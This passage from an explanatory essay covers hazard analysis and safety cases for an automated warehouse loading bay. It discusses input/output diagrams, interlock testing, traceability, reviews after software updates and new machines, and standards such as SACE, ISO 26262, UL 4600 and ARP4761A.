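An input/output diagram could have helped with these faults, but not with all the others. In about half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly, which a complete list of inputs and outputs does not reveal. The counts exclude any errors that the tests missed.

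Both studies suggest that an assessor should look most closely at links between organisations. In the bay, the assessor could ask the truck's maker, the loader's maker and the warehouse's technicians whom they call when something goes wrong. If the loader's technicians often call the company that services the dock lighting, the diagram may need a flow from the lights to the loader's cameras. Recording a week of network traffic would reveal signals missing from the diagram. Neither check would reveal the loader's push on the trailer, so someone also has to run the loader hard and measure what moves.

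No search can prove that the diagram is complete, but an assessor can look at what the latest searches found. If the traffic recording added nine signals, the diagram was not ready. When a recording adds none, the assessor can be more confident about signals, but the recording gives no information about heat, force or vibration.

### Finding the hazards and deciding what to do

An assessor needs the answers to the six questions for each flow and the reasons behind every "no hazard" conclusion. Under NASA's software handbook, assurance staff should confirm that hazard reports contain all known ways software could lead to a hazard, whether by acting, failing to act or acting incorrectly. Because this check covers only known ways, a report can pass it and still omit a hazard that nobody thought of.

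Hawkins and colleagues add a check on decisions. The analyst combines what is true, what the system believes and what it could do, then works out the result of each combination. When the bay controller decides whether to admit the loader, the trailer is docked or not, the controller believes it is docked or not, and the loader enters or waits, which gives eight combinations. In the most dangerous one, the trailer is undocked, the controller believes it is docked, and the loader enters. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest an extra guide word, "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but believable, such as the half-metre position error.

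The main objection to relying on any analysis is that another team might have found different hazards, as the Stuttgart experiment with students suggests. A second team can test this by analysing a sample of the links without seeing the first team's answers. If it finds several new hazards, the rest of the table needs rechecking. Even if it finds none, both teams may have missed the same hazards, particularly if they trained together.

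The assessor then checks that every hazard has a treatment. If the team decided to accept a hazard, the record must give the reasons, the name of whoever agreed, and the conditions under which the decision holds. Teams can be tempted to accept hazards that are hard to fix, and small risks add up. If the team accepts 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury in a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 500. The team therefore needs a limit on the total risk for the bay.

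There is no agreed way to set that limit. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to a separate process. They cite a consultation in which the UK Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. An assessor can check whether the bay meets the limit its owner chose, and whether the people at risk had a say in that choice, but cannot derive the limit from the diagram.

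Treating a hazard can also create new ones. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the failure analysis after any design change made to control a hazard. The bay's dock switch was such a change, and it introduced the tail-lift problem.

### Interlocks that work when needed

The evidence for an interlock includes checks of its logic, physical tests, and records of how it has performed in service. A proof can't replace a physical test, or the reverse, because the proof covers the logic in the model and the test covers the actual switch, wiring and brakes.

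Tests alone rarely establish that an interlock is very reliable. If it has worked on all of *n* realistic demands, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3/*n* of such demands. Showing that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row. With one test per delivery and 100 deliveries a week, this would take 30 weeks. The team can reduce the number of tests by using suppliers' reliability data for parts such as switches, provided the data come from similar conditions.

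Conditions matter because a switch that lasts for years in a clean factory may jam within a month in a dusty one. The Global Mining Guidelines Group, a network that includes mining companies and equipment suppliers, wrote its *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) for autonomous mine vehicles. The Group warns that many industrial safety components are not rugged enough for mines and suggests trials in active operations.

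Engineers test the situations they have thought of, but accidents tend to happen in others, so records from service help. The Group recommends that the system itself log each demand on a safety function, rather than relying on someone to notice and report it. In the bay, a log might show that the loader interlock acted 40 times in a month when the team had expected it to act once. Even if the interlock worked every time, that would mean something upstream was not behaving as the analysis assumed.

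### From a flow to a test

All this evidence concerns a particular version of the system, and the version in service may differ. To check whether it still applies, an assessor needs traceability, which means recorded links from each flow to the hazards it can cause, from each hazard to its treatment, and from each treatment to its test. The table shows these links for one hazard in the bay.

| Step | Record |
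|---|---|
| **Flow** | "Truck parked", from positioning to the bay controller |
| **Deviation** | Wrong: the truck has stopped half a metre short |
| **Hazard** | The loader drives out while there is a gap between the dock and the trailer |
| **Treatment** | The loader interlock, which requires a pressed dock switch and a parking brake that is on |
| **Assumptions** | Only the floor of a docked trailer presses the switch; the switch has opened since the last delivery |
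| **Test** | Park a trailer half a metre short, send "truck parked", command entry, and check that the loader stays out |
| **As deployed** | Version of the interlock program, model and position of the switch, date and result of the last test |

An engineer can follow the links forwards to check whether the hazard has a treatment and the treatment has a test, or backwards to find out why the interlock exists. An engineer who wants to remove the dock switch to save money can then see which hazard would return. The designers of the Therac-25 had no such record for the circuits they left out.

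A link alone proves little, because anyone can link a hazard to an irrelevant test. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want an explanation of why each lower-level requirement is enough to meet the one above it. In this example, the explanation is that the switch measures the trailer's position without using the truck's estimate. Without that explanation, a later engineer might replace the switch with a second copy of the "truck parked" message without breaking any link in the table.

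### A software update

Suppose the truck's maker updates the positioning software so that it sends "truck parked" as soon as the truck stops, two seconds earlier than before. This saves time at docks with human drivers. The warehouse team starts its review with the positioning component, which has four outputs on the diagram and two inputs from the surroundings, the sensor signals and the electricity. The table has six questions for each flow, so the team needs to recheck 36 answers. It needs to recheck the rest of the table only if one of these answers changes.

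The answer for "early" does change. The message now arrives before the parking brake is on during every delivery, not just after a rare error. The loader interlock still blocks entry until the brake is on, so its test would still pass. But the team had expected the interlock to act about once a month. At that rate, if it fails on one demand in 1,000, it would fail to block the loader about once in 83 years. With 100 deliveries a week, there are now 5,200 demands and about five failures a year. Most would be harmless, because the brake would come on before the loader reached the trailer. Even so, the reason for accepting the remaining risk no longer holds, although the interlock itself has not changed.

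The warehouse can do this work only if it knows about the update. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends that suppliers issue release notes, which typically cover new features, known problems and suggested tests, and that they design updates so that the operator can return to the old version. A note that mentions only "bug fixes and improvements" would not be enough for this work. The warehouse could also require the truck to send its version number at the gate, and the bay controller would refuse docking mode to any version the team had not reviewed.

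Software companies may object that they release updates faster than anyone can review them. Traceability reduces the work, but it also limits the review to recorded links. If new software makes the truck's computer run hotter and the diagram doesn't show heat as an output, the team will not re-examine the camera in the same cabinet. Lutz recommended telling both development and test teams about changes that seem to involve one component but later affect others. A sensible compromise is to repeat the tests for the most serious hazards after every update, even when no recorded link connects the update to those hazards.

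### A new machine in the bay

The effects of adding a new system are harder to trace than those of updating an existing one, because the diagram has no links for the new system yet. If the warehouse buys a floor-cleaning robot, the diagram grows from 10 boxes to 11, which adds 20 ordered pairs. The team has to fill in a new row and a new column, and also check the existing entries, because the robot may have made some of them wrong.

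The truck interlock, for example, treats the loader as out of the trailer when something holds down a switch in the loader's parking place. When the team designed the interlock, the loader was the only machine in the bay heavy enough to hold the switch down. The cleaning robot may also be heavy enough. If it stops on the switch while the loader is inside the trailer, the interlock can give the truck its turn to move, and the truck may drive away with the loader half out. The robot also leaves the floor wet, which makes it easier for the loader to push the truck away from the dock.

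The team will miss both problems if it only asks what signals the robot sends, since the robot may send none. It has to check whether each recorded assumption is still true with the robot in the bay. The assumption "Only the loader can press the parking switch" is clearly false. A switch that responds only to a coded tag on the loader would solve the problem, and the team would then repeat the test with the robot parked on the switch.

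Assumptions also fail when nothing obvious has changed. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) points out that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated, highly interactive systems after deployment. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends keeping a live hazard log that connects risks, assumptions and safety requirements, and regularly reviewing it against operational data. At the bay, each review could start with the interlock's log, the near misses and the list of machines that have entered since the last review.

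The assessor should also compare the records with the bay itself by reading the version numbers from the machines, checking the part numbers on the switches, and looking for clamps, magnets and spare keys. A safety case for version 1.4 provides little evidence that a bay running version 1.6 with a clamped switch is safe.

### What current guidance requires

Hawkins and colleagues provide the most detailed guidance on building such an argument for an autonomous system. Their method, SACE, has eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. Each stage has a template for part of the safety case, which the team completes using the documents it produces during that stage. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim such as "all hazardous scenarios are identified" into smaller claims until each has evidence. The method also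 calls for separate arguments about whether the documents themselves deserve confidence, so a team has to justify its list of hazards as well as its treatment of each one.

SACE covers the work before deployment, so it helps least with keeping the safety case true in service. Because it treats one autonomous system at a time, the bay's team would need one SACE argument for the truck, another for the loader, and a further argument for the two together.

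The mining guideline focuses more on operation and the division of responsibility. The supplier writes a safety case for a general use, such as underground mining, and the mine operator writes one for the particular site. The operator's case covers the system from introduction to retirement, including updates. A company that connects systems not designed to work together may have to repeat the compliance tests. But the guideline excludes machine learning, as well as decisions that a system derives from sensors and processing algorithms. This excludes the bay's person detector and perhaps its positioning software.

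Carmakers work with several standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It starts by defining the system's boundary, its interfaces and its assumed interactions with the rest of the vehicle, and it requires a safety case and an analysis of the impact of changes. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because a sensor works as designed but not well enough for the situation. The half-metre position error could fall under either standard, depending on whether it was within the specification, so a team that divides the work between two groups has to make sure that one of them is responsible for it.

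UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) deals specifically with safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what the safety case must address and requires the developer to monitor whether the case's claims remain true once the vehicles are in service.

In civil aviation, the main guidelines are ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. SAE International, an engineering association, published both in December 2023. Zonal safety analysis, one of the methods in ARP4761A, examines everything installed in one physical area of the aircraft, whether or not the systems exchange signals, so it can find two wires that run too close together, as on the 737 MAX. The new edition also describes a way to trace how an initial failure spreads from one system to the next, much like following links on an input/output diagram.

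None of these documents requires the exact diagram and interlock record used for the bay, but they call for most of the same content. A team can therefore usually reuse its tables as evidence instead of producing a second set for the assessor.

### A tidy diagram and false confidence

A finished diagram, with a flow or a dash in every square, can make people stop looking for missing flows. Something similar happened at Pratt & Whitney, which used a shared requirements document to encourage teams in different groups to talk to each other. In two cases, teams followed the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. According to Sosa and colleagues, a meeting would have revealed loads between their components that the document did not define and that later caused problems. Another team realised that a planned fan test would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged a meeting.

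The document may not have caused the two failures, since busy teams might have skipped the meetings anyway, but it did give them a reasonable excuse. The Global Mining Guidelines Group describes a related risk when companies connect several systems. Normal operation is easier to understand than exceptions and new kinds of failure, so a team that understands the normal case may become too confident about the rest.

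It is better to record how the team established each entry than to leave the diagram untidy, because nobody could check an untidy diagram. A dash might be marked "tested", "from the supplier's manual" or "assumed". If 30 of the bay's 41 dashes are marked "assumed", the assessor knows where to start. The team can also keep earlier versions of the diagram to show how many flows each review added and whether that number is falling.

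The assessor can also test the reviewers. Before a review, someone removes ten known flows from a copy of the diagram without telling the reviewers which ones. If they notice only six, they would probably miss at least four in ten of the flows that the original diagram omits, and likely more, because someone had already found the ten that were removed.
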